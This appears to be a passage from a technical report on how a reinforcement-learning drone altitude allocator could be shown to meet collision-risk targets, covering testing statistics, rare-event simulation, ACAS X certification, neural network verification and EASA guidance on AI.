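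Past incidents would be a poor source for the breach rate. Brooker made this point about the scheme for pilots, because the recorded incidents happened under controllers working with largely fixed routes. Records from drones on fixed layers would be a poor guide to a learned allocator for the same reason. The breach rate has to be estimated from real or simulated traffic that the allocator controls.

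### Simulating the whole traffic system

A developer might reply that these assumptions belong to a 1960s method that is no longer needed. Fast-time simulation can run a day of traffic with thousands of drones in far less than a day, with the allocator making its decisions throughout. Passing frequency is then a result of the simulation instead of an input. The simulation also includes any chains of conflicts the policy causes, any rush hours in the demand, and wrong assignments at the rate the policy makes them in the simulated traffic.

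This reply is largely right about exposure, averaging and chains, and it has precedents. Klein Obbink (2005) used a stochastic hybrid model to assess the risk of free flight, in which aircraft choose their own routes and keep themselves apart. Such a model combines continuous motion with sudden random changes, such as equipment failures, so it can represent faults and traffic together.

But a simulation contains only the errors that someone puts into it. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* simulates air taxis that all fly at the same altitude, and counts a collision when two pass within 10 m horizontally. The resulting hourly collision rate therefore cannot show the effect of height errors or a wrong choice of layer. The simulated tests of altitude policies do include layers, but they describe no errors in sensing height.

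If the simulation draws a separate random error for each drone, it assumes that errors are independent, as the RVSM formula does, but less visibly. To represent shared errors, developers would have to add delayed feeds, wrong pressure settings and lost satellite signals that affect many drones at once. Brooker recommends a similar test for pilots, with deliberate errors hidden in long stretches of normal operation to see whether the later barriers catch them. Brooker also doubts that modelling products closed to outside scrutiny could convince an authority. Rival companies that keep their policies secret would face the same problem, because a simulation of their shared airspace has to include every policy in use there.

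The analytical models are still useful as an independent check on the simulation. If a simulation of traffic cruising in fixed layers, with no conflict resolution, produces far more or fewer conflicts than the formula of Sunil and colleagues predicts, one of the two is probably wrong. Developers can look for the mistake before they switch on the allocator, because after that no formula can predict the number of conflicts as closely.

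Collisions are also too rare to count in an ordinary simulation, although special methods can concentrate the computing effort on the dangerous cases. Only measurements from real drones can show whether a bell curve or a double exponential better describes large height errors. In the 32 m layers calculated above, the choice between them changed the overlap probability by a factor of nearly 1,900.

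## How much testing would show that a learned allocator meets the target?

Showing with 95% confidence that an allocator meets a target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour would require about 30 million flight hours under its control without a collision. Simulation can provide equivalent evidence in days, but only if the simulator includes everything that could cause a collision. Retraining the policy puts much of that evidence in doubt.

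### The bound for zero collisions

If collisions happen independently at a constant rate λ per flight hour, the chance of having none in T flight hours is e^(−λT). That chance is 5% when λT is about 3. A test of T hours without a collision therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

λ = 3/T.

The table applies this to two targets. The last column uses the 51 million flight hours a year from Xue and colleagues' illustrative traffic level.

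| Target per flight hour | Collision-free hours needed | With 100 drones always in the air | With heavy city traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 34 years | 7 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁸ | 685 years | 12 years |

The second row treats each collision as one event, but RVSM counts a collision as two accidents, so testing against its target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ would actually take 1.2 billion hours. The last column assumes heavy traffic, which an authority would have to allow under the allocator before anyone had shown that the allocator was safe.

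Existing tests are much smaller than this. The trial near Valencia lasted fewer than 30 flight hours and had no collisions, which rules out only rates above about one collision every ten flight hours. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated roughly 67,500 flight hours per method. Even with no collisions, a test of that size would give an upper bound of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per flight hour, more than 400 times the 10⁻⁷ target.

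The allocator also has to be considerably safer than the target, or it will probably fail the test. If its true collision rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30 million hours without a collision. At half that rate the chance is 22%, and at a tenth it is 74%. A test with one collision can still show that the allocator meets the target, but it requires about 47 million hours in total.

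### What simulation saves

Simulation lets the developer count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead of collisions and skip the uneventful flying in between. Suppose there are 1.5 distinct encounters per flight hour and one NMAC in ten is a collision. A target of 10⁻⁷ then allows

10⁻⁷ / (1.5 × 0.1) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ NMACs per encounter.

The rule of three applies to encounters as well as hours, so the developer needs 3 / (6.7 × 10⁻⁷), or about 4.5 million, independent encounters without an NMAC. These encounters represent 3 million flight hours instead of 30 million. At a tenth of a second per encounter, one processor could run them all in five days.

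The reduction in testing depends on the assumed rate of 0.1 collisions per NMAC. With the rate of 0.01 calculated earlier for small delivery drones at random heights, 450,000 encounters would be enough. The developer would need evidence for whichever rate they used.

The encounters must also be independent. If a frozen data feed typically causes five NMACs at once, a test with no NMACs limits how often such groups occur, so the developer needs five times as many encounters to establish the same NMAC rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) attempts to deal with this problem by calculating cautious reliability claims from tests whose results may be related.

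An allocator affects which encounters happen, so the developer has to simulate whole traffic flows instead of a fixed set of encounters. The simulation has to cover 3 million flight hours without a near mid-air collision. With 100 drones in the air at once, that is 30,000 hours of traffic, which 100 processors could simulate in 30 hours if each ran ten times faster than real time.

### Why the simulator becomes the limit

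Running more simulations reduces the random error in a simulated collision rate but doesn't correct the simulator's bias. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, divide the difference between a simulated and a real-world estimate into these two errors and the random error in the real data. If a simulator leaves out a fault that causes one collision per million flight hours, the true rate is at least ten times the 10⁻⁷ target, however many encounters the developer simulates.

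Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether a simulator is accurate enough, and illustrate it with invented results for a self-driving car. The car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants at least 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but gets only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The developer then improves the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios. This passes the test, and the developer goes on to simulate 50,000 scenarios.

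This works because near misses are common in the example. In a real trial with 500 drone encounters, an allocator close to its target would almost certainly have no NMACs. A simulator that never produced an NMAC would match that result, even if it left out every serious fault. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for rare failures, and say that confidence in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and development.

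It would make sense to check an allocator's simulator against events common enough to measure, such as height errors, communication delays and losses of separation. The Valencia trial had 370 conflicts and 18 losses of separation, so comparing a simulator with it could show whether the simulator's ratio between the two is badly wrong. The trial's two NMACs would be too few to show much about the last step before a collision.

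The level of detail in the records also affects the assessment. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. They found that records that do not distinguish these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An operator's records should likewise show whether, before a loss of separation, the allocator ordered a level change it should not have or failed to order one it should have.

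### The argument that testing cannot show very high reliability

The difficulty of showing by testing that failures are rare enough is much older than learned policies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. NASA's drone target is at that boundary, and the RVSM target is much stricter.

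Finding and fixing faults would also take too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on a given input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one fault and 0.0008 after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

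Adding backup software does not remove the need for testing either. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only when at least two fail together. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If joint failures actually happened once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely reveal none, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the versions failed independently. The same problem applies to an allocator backed by a conflict monitor, because showing directly that the two rarely fail together would take about as much testing as the complete system.

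Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. For an assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

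After 10,000 collision-free hours, there is only an even chance that the next 10,000 will also be collision-free. For a 95% chance, the collision-free test would have to be 19 times as long as the period being predicted.

Other evidence, such as a development method's track record, gives only limited support. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, an assessor with no other knowledge would give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of also succeeding, which is encouraging but far from enough for a target of 10⁻⁷.

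Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, meeting their requirement would take more than a million years for a system with ten inputs per second, but only 16 days for one with a single input per month. Encounter simulation benefits from this exception because encounters occur only 1.5 times per hour. An allocator makes decisions every few seconds, though, so treating an encounter as a single input is reasonable only if the simulation includes all the decisions that led to it.

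### The Bayesian reply

Under Littlewood and Strigini's result, an assessor can still have good reasons to expect a system to be safe, but it is hard to turn those reasons into a complete probability distribution without adding assumptions that nobody can defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and then finds the least favourable distribution that fits them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early work on basing cautious claims on limited expert judgement.

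Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Let p be the higher rate that the test is meant to rule out. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest only just above p, where an unsafe system is hardest to detect. After n units of driving or flying without failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

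C = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

By a standard calculation, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million such miles, while one who was 10% confident of this would need 476 million.

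The next table applies the formula to an allocator with a target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour and an engineering goal of 10⁻⁹.

| Prior confidence that the allocator meets the goal of 10⁻⁹ | Collision-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million |
| 50% | 30 million |
| 80% | 16 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no testing, so certification depends on what justifies that confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The equivalent for an allocator might be a hand-written check that blocks any level change into occupied airspace. Without such a safeguard, it is hard to see how anyone could justify 90% confidence that a neural network is 100 times safer than required.

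The method also requires much more testing after a failure. With 90% prior confidence, a single collision would raise the requirement from 7.5 million to about 190 million hours, if the assessor assumes only that the true rate cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵. Under the distribution that is now least favourable, a good allocator almost never has collisions, so one collision is strong evidence that the allocator is bad. A better-justified lower limit would reduce the increase.

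In a favourable case, conservative Bayesian inference therefore reduces the testing required by a factor of four, to 7.5 million flight hours. That would still take 100 drones about nine years of continuous flight. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

### Simulating rare events efficiently

Special simulation methods can estimate very small probabilities with far fewer runs, but they do not correct the simulator's bias.

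**Importance sampling** is the general name for what Kochenderfer and colleagues did when they drew mostly close encounters and weighted the results to correct for it. Analysts can do the same with faults:

1. Choose a condition that makes NMACs more likely, such as a frozen position feed.
2. Simulate it far more often than it happens in reality.
3. Multiply each NMAC by the condition's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency.
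4. Average over all the runs.

Suppose a feed freezes in one encounter in 100,000, and half of those encounters end in an NMAC. The true probability of an NMAC from a frozen feed is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, so ordinary simulation would produce one on average every 200,000 runs. If the analyst freezes the feed in half the runs, a quarter of all runs end in an NMAC. Weighting each of those NMACs by 10⁻⁵ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ gives the correct average of 0.25 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

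The method depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the policy also makes a fatal mistake in one particular arrangement of traffic, which is unrelated to frozen feeds and occurs in one encounter in 100,000. The true probability is now 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. In 10,000 runs, the analyst has about a 90% chance of never seeing that arrangement. The estimate would then be a third of the true value, with an apparent standard error of less than 2%.

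**Splitting** does not require the analyst to choose a dangerous condition in advance. It breaks the path to a collision into stages, such as a conflict, a loss of separation, an NMAC and finally contact. In the version that uses an interacting particle system, each "particle" is a complete copy of the simulated traffic:

1. Start many copies and run each until it reaches the first stage or the flight ends.
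2. Record the share that reached it.
3. Discard the others and duplicate the successful copies to restore the original number.
4. Continue from there with new random errors and repeat for each later stage.
5. Multiply the shares together.

If one copy in ten reaches the next stage at each of six stages, the probability of reaching the last is 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 copies per stage, this takes 6,000 partial runs, while ordinary simulation would take a million full runs on average to produce one such event. *Final Report on Monte Carlo speed-up studies* (Blom and Bakker, 2011) describes a first stage reached by one run in 10 to 100, with each later stage about ten times rarer than the one before.

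The estimate converges to the true probability under certain conditions, mainly that the process has the strong Markov property. This means the future depends only on the present state, even when the simulation pauses at a random moment such as the start of a conflict. If a policy uses its previous action or the number of climbs so far, as in Murthy and colleagues' study, each copy must include that information. The process must also be a semimartingale, a broad class of random processes that can be separated into a trend and random fluctuations.

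Splitting is useful only if the simulation includes randomness. A frozen policy may always choose the same action in the same situation, so without wind, sensor errors or other random inputs, every copy would repeat the same flight.

Rare faults can still be missing from the initial copies. If a feed is frozen in one run in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 10,000 initial copies includes that fault, even if it causes most real collisions. Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021) address this for drones and air taxis by calculating the risk separately for different system-wide failures. NLR (2021) built a demonstrator that uses interacting particles to estimate collision risk and tried it on drone and air taxi traffic in an urban area. Separate calculations work for failures that analysts can list, such as a loss of satellite positioning, but analysts could not list an unknown weakness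 in a neural network.

**Adaptive stress testing** looks for failures instead of estimating their frequency. Researchers first used it on ACAS X, the airborne collision avoidance system. A search program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. It earns a reward for causing an NMAC and a penalty for using unlikely disturbances, so over many runs it looks for the most probable path to failure:

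maximise Σ log P(disturbance at each step), subject to an NMAC occurring.

Searching for paths to a collision could be a good way to find mistakes before an allocator flies. But it doesn't provide a collision rate to compare with a target, because the probability of one path is only part of the total probability of a collision, and a search that finds no collision may have missed the paths that lead to one.

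### Collision risk without controllers

iFly, a European research project that ran from 2007 to 2011, is probably the largest application of splitting to aircraft separation. It studied an operation called A3, in which airliners would keep themselves apart without air traffic controllers. Researchers agreed that this could improve safety in quiet airspace, but they disagreed about whether it could ever be safe over Europe, and nobody knew at what traffic level it would become unsafe.

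In *Final Report on Accident Risk Assessment of the A3 operation*, Blom and Bakker (2011) simulated two-aircraft encounters, eight-aircraft encounters and dense random traffic. The project aimed to handle three to six times the traffic of 2005, and its model included pilots, equipment and the interactions between them, in both normal and abnormal conditions. Blom and Bakker compared the estimated risk in dense traffic with a future target level of safety and concluded that A3 could safely handle very high en-route demand. A sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when the assumptions change, showed that the operation performed better than they had expected.

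This is good evidence that analysts can estimate collision risk for a whole traffic system in which aircraft respond to one another, as they would have to for an allocator. It is weaker evidence that a learned allocator would pass, because A3 resolved conflicts with an explicit geometric method that analysts could inspect and model. The aircraft were also airliners at cruising altitude, with far more space and much better height-keeping than small drones over a city.

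### Isolated failures in a learned policy

Testing a bridge under an unusually heavy load provides evidence about lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software tests rarely support this kind of inference, because software can fail on a particular combination of ordinary inputs. A learned allocator has the same problem because it picks the command with the highest score. Even if its network's scores change smoothly, the command can switch from "stay" to "descend" when a neighbouring drone moves by a metre.

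Suppose a policy has ten separate weaknesses, each of which causes an NMAC in one encounter in ten million. Together they cause 10⁻⁶ NMACs per encounter, above the limit of 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ calculated earlier. A test of 4.5 million encounters has a 99% chance of finding at least one weakness, so the policy will almost certainly fail. But the test will find only three or four of them on average. If the developer fixes those, six or seven will remain, and the risk may be just below the limit. The next version can then pass, either by chance or because it meets the limit.

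Whether testing by category of scenario would do better than random testing depends on where the weaknesses are. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper compares the two. If a weakness lies in one category and the tester divides the effort equally among n categories, testing by category is better when that category makes up much less than 1/n of real operation. Otherwise, random testing can be better, because it concentrates on the situations that occur most often.

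Finding more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer, either. In data from large software systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of operation. If a stress test found only faults like these, fixing them would hardly change the collision rate. Sampling can put an upper bound on the combined frequency of weaknesses, but showing that none exist in some range of inputs would take formal verification of the network.

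### Which evidence remains valid after retraining?

Retraining changes the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its actions. The new policy may behave almost identically or quite differently, and a small change in average behaviour can hide a new weakness. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix to ordinary software can do, and that a long period of operation without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

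Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated how much testing a new version would need if the old one had already driven 69 million miles without a death. The amount depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. The last column applies their formula to an allocator that has already flown the 7.5 million hours in the earlier table.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further hours for the allocator |
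|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 2 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 19 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the original, the new version needs more testing than the original did. The calculation for the original started with 90% confidence that it met its engineering goal, while the calculation for the new version assumes only that it is probably no worse than the original. If the hand-written checks also justified 90% confidence that the new version met the goal, the assessor could start again with the new version and need 7.5 million hours of testing.

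More recently, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) also found, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, that old evidence is worth something, but much less than new evidence. They consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, where the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter scenarios eventually stops helping. The calculation would suit a frozen allocator that an operator wanted to use in another city. The paper mentions retraining as another kind of change, but leaves changes to the system itself for future work.

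For an allocator, it helps to separate evidence about the policy from evidence about everything around it:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Measurements of height errors, wind and communication delays | Still valid if the drones and equipment have not changed |
| Tests of hand-written safety checks | Still valid if the checks do not rely on how the old policy behaved |
| Validation of the simulator | Valid for the kinds of traffic already checked, but the new policy may create others |
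| Simulated encounter, NMAC and collision rates | The developer must run the simulations again |
| Failures found by stress testing | Useful as test cases, but the search must start again |
| Collision-free flight hours | Partial credit at most, depending on the case that the new policy is no worse |

After retraining, rerunning the simulations may take only days, but replacing millions of real flight hours could take years. Developers therefore have a strong reason to retrain rarely and to base as much of the safety argument as possible on checks and measurements that do not depend on the policy's weights. They also need to keep some test scenarios out of training. If they retrain a policy on every failure they find and then test it on the same failures, a perfect score may show only that it has learned those cases.

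## What do certification authorities ask of computed and learned decision logic?

Aviation authorities have already accepted computer-generated decision logic in ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems. The developers of ACAS X published the logic in industry standards and supported it with very large numbers of simulated encounters. The developer of a learned allocator has no equivalent route to acceptance. As of early December 2026, EASA's guidance on reinforcement learning is still a draft, the US has not issued a final rule for drone traffic services, and no authority has announced a collision rate that an allocator must meet.

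### How ACAS X computes its advice

TCAS, the avoidance system on today's airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. For ACAS X, its successor, they instead specified how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer derived the best advice for each situation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the approach for the FAA. The ACAS X family includes Xa for airliners, Xu for larger drones and sXu for small ones.

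Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The vertical logic describes an encounter by the height difference between the two aircraft, the climb rate of each, the time until they are close horizontally, and the advice already in force. The computation then goes as follows:

1. Divide each quantity into a grid of values, so that every combination is one state.
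2. Specify the probability of moving from each state to each other state in the next second, treating the aircraft's vertical accelerations as partly random.
3. Give each outcome a cost, with a very large one for an NMAC and small ones for alerting the pilot or reversing earlier advice.
4. Start at the moment when the aircraft are closest, where the cost of each state is known, and work backwards one second at a time.
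5. Store the expected cost of every action in every state in a table.

Step 4 is dynamic programming. The cost J of being in state s is

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

where C is the immediate cost of action a, and P is the probability that a leads from s to s′.

Suppose an NMAC costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01, and the last useful moment to alert is 20 seconds before the paths cross. At that moment, an aircraft on a threatening path has a 2% chance of an NMAC if it carries on and a 0.1% chance if it climbs. Carrying on costs 0.02. Alerting costs 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, so the table's advice is to climb. Now go back ten seconds, when there is only a 30% chance that the path will still be threatening at the 20-second mark. Waiting costs 0.3 × 0.011 = 0.0033, while alerting at once costs at least 0.01. The best action is to wait, although nobody wrote a rule about premature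 alerts. (These numbers are invented.)

The exact state is uncertain in flight because the system's sensors are imperfect. The system therefore weights the stored costs for several possible states by how likely each state is, and picks the action with the lowest average cost. It also adds some costs during flight, for example to stop both aircraft from climbing.

Reinforcement learning addresses the same mathematical problem as dynamic programming, with rewards in place of costs. Dynamic programming calculates a value for every state on the grid, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a network using only the situations that arise in training. An allocator's developer could not simply switch to dynamic programming, because the table of values would be too big. If three numbers describe each neighbouring drone and each number can take ten values, ten neighbours give 10³⁰ combinations.

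The costs in ACAS X are as much a matter of judgement as the reward weights in Murthy and colleagues' noise study, but ACAS X's developers did not have to defend each cost. They adjusted the costs, recomputed the tables and simulated the result until the system performed acceptably. An authority could likewise judge an allocator's reward only by the collisions it leads to.

### How ACAS X won acceptance

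Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, write performance standards for aircraft equipment. RTCA published DO-385 for the airliner version in 2018, DO-386 for Xu in 2020 and DO-396 for sXu in 2022. The standards specify the logic itself, so manufacturers do not design their own. They must show that their equipment reproduces the specified behaviour, and the FAA can then approve it against the standard.

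The safety argument therefore has two parts. Conventional software methods can show that a device reads the table correctly. Most of the evidence that the table's advice is good comes from simulation with encounter models, such as the radar-based one that Kochenderfer and colleagues built in 2008. ACAS X's developers counted alerts as well as near mid-air collisions, because pilots may stop trusting a system that alerts too often. In their simulations, ACAS X had fewer of both than TCAS.

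For small drones avoiding crewed aircraft, ASTM F3442 requires a risk ratio of at most 0.30 when the other aircraft is not broadcasting its position and 0.18 when it is. It also limits how often a drone may lose a larger margin known as "well clear", which is 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically. A drone with a detect-and-avoid system may lose that margin at most 50% as often as one without it when the other aircraft is not broadcasting, and 40% as often when it is.

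These limits are modest compared with the proposed collision targets. If an avoidance system achieved a risk ratio of 0.18 between drones, it would reduce Xue and colleagues' assumed rate of 10⁻⁴ collisions per flight hour to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 180 times NASA's target. A system that meets the risk ratio works reasonably well as the last layer, but the layers before it must provide most of the reduction.

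### Compressing the tables into neural networks

ACAS X also offers the best-studied example of a neural network that makes avoidance decisions. The table for an early version of ACAS Xu, which gives turn advice, needed more than 2 gigabytes of storage, too much for many aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained networks to imitate the table. The networks needed about a thousandth of the storage and were slightly safer and more efficient than the table in simulations.

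Most later research uses a version with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five actions (no advice, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn), and the system selects the action with the lowest score.

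A small error in an action's score usually does no harm, but when two actions have nearly equal scores, it can change a left turn into a right one. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily in training when those errors could change which action scored best. This made harmful changes rarer but did not rule them out.

### What formal verification has proved

Simulation can test only some of the possible inputs. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about all inputs in a given range. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied it to the 45 networks. For example, they checked whether a network never outputs "no advice" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

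Reluplex proves a property by searching for an input that violates it. Each of the 300 units in a network outputs either zero or its input, depending on the input's sign. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether any input in the range violates the property. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ patterns would be impossible, so Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. If no case contains a violation, the property holds for the entire range.

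Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Reluplex proved most of them for most of the networks they checked, found exceptions to some, and timed out on others. Each exception is a specific input that a developer can use to test a repaired network.

But all ten properties concern a single decision. A network could pass every one and still lead an aircraft into a collision through a sequence of individually reasonable turns. Proving that no collision happens requires a model of how both aircraft move after each decision, which verifiers call closed-loop analysis. Here the results differ:

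| Study | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* | Networks inspired by ACAS X, giving either vertical or horizontal advice | Proved safe within set limits on how the aircraft move. Looser limits allowed potentially unsafe encounters. |
| Bak and Tran (2022), *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* | The 45 networks for the early Xu | Found collisions, even with perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight |

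Bak and Tran's result is all the more striking because these networks had been a standard test for verification tools for five years. It shows that proving a set of properties can establish little about collisions. It is not evidence that the approved system is unsafe, because it concerns a research prototype and the Xu standard uses tables.

Tables also need checking. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved, under stated assumptions, which vertical manoeuvres are safe in which geometries. They compared these results with the advice given by a development version of ACAS X and found situations in which the two conflicted.

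To work around the networks' weaknesses, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues propose in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) using a network where verification shows that it is sound and the original table elsewhere. An allocator trained by reinforcement learning has no such table, because nobody has computed the right answer for each state. A verifier therefore has nothing to compare the network with and must write down the required properties instead.

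A hand-written check can enforce an easily stated property, such as "never descend if another drone is within 150 m at the level below", without any proof about the network. Verification would be more valuable for failures that no simple check can catch, such as two drones moving into the same gap or a chain of level changes. Ruling those out means proving closed-loop properties of many drones at once, while the ACAS X studies dealt with two aircraft.

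### Where the precedent stops

ACAS X shows that authorities will accept logic that no engineer wrote line by line. This precedent supports only part of the case for certifying an allocator, mainly because developers can evaluate a last-resort system such as ACAS X on a fixed set of encounters, whereas an allocator affects which encounters occur.

The ACAS X logic is also fixed and public. Every manufacturer implements the same specification for a given version, and changing the tables requires new simulations and a new edition of the standard. If operators each trained their own policies, like the companies in Sharifi and colleagues' study, and could retrain them at any time, an authority would keep receiving new policies, each of which might interact differently with the others. Standardising one allocator for a whole city would be much closer to the ACAS X approach, but it would reduce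 competition between operators.

The standards process took about a decade for a function that all airlines need. The same effort on an allocator tuned to one city's streets and delivery hubs would serve a much smaller market.

### European guidance on AI

EASA has the most developed plan for approving AI in aviation. Its guidance sorts applications into levels by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) describes these levels in a conference paper: Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems make decisions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

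An allocator that changes drones' heights in flight would almost certainly be Level 3. If 100 drones climbed as often as the aircraft in Murthy and colleagues' simulations, a supervisor would have to follow nearly two climbs a second, plus the descents. An allocator that only proposes an arrangement of layers for the next day could be Level 1 or 2, because a person would have time to review the proposal.

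The guidance appears in non-binding concept papers. The latest final version, EASA's Issue 02 of March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03 of June 2026, on which EASA invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026), is the first to add reinforcement learning and Level 3. The draft covers the kind of learning and the degree of automation that an in-flight allocator would use, but developers cannot yet rely on its wording.

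EASA's conference paper indicates that an authority would ask a developer to declare the conditions in which the system is meant to work (its operational domain) and show that it performs safely throughout them. Tests should include abnormal and extreme conditions. The developer would also need to show that the policy handles situations outside its training and explain how the operator would detect a drop in performance after deployment. EASA adds that a learned model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". An allocator's data come from simulated traffic, so the authority would need to examine the simulator too.

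Declaring an operational domain is harder for an allocator than for a camera that recognises runways. The camera's software does not change how a runway looks, but the allocator's decisions affect how many drones are in each layer, which is one of the conditions it operates in. A developer could declare a limit on total traffic over the city, which depends on demand, but would still have to show that the policy never creates local crowding outside the tested conditions.

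mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and aims to keep the uncertainty within bounds. Air traffic systems would receive a software assurance level, which sets how much scrutiny they need based on the harm a failure could cause. A system shown to improve overall safety could drop one level, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

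The post also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to collect data. In the usual form of shadow testing, the system makes decisions that nobody carries out. This would be an easy way to find out whether an allocator receives bad position data or makes obviously wrong assignments. It could not measure the collision rate under the allocator, because the traffic would still follow the old rules.

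Allocators that work before take-off may be easier to certify. EASA's conference paper suggests that an AI tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The Delft policy that assigns directions to layers produces a plan that conventional software could check for missing directions or overcrowded layers. To count as full verification, the check would also need to show that the plan is safe, which might take a large simulation because the plan affects conflict rates across a city.

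### From guidance to European rules

Binding requirements are coming through a separate rulemaking task. Under the EU's AI Act, aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety and says it is aiming for a general framework that could later extend across aviation.

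That framework does not yet cover a learned allocator. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. Supervised learning trains on examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without them. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to apply the framework to specific fields of aviation. EASA did not include this second proposal in the recent work it listed in its September paper.

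EASA clearly intends to include drone traffic services eventually. Its terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the U-space regulation among the rules to amend and U-space service providers among the organisations affected. Waller's EASA slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, name conflict management in U-space as a concrete use of AI. Until the amendments take effect, a developer in Europe would have to satisfy rules written for conventional software and use the draft guidance to judge what else the authority might want.

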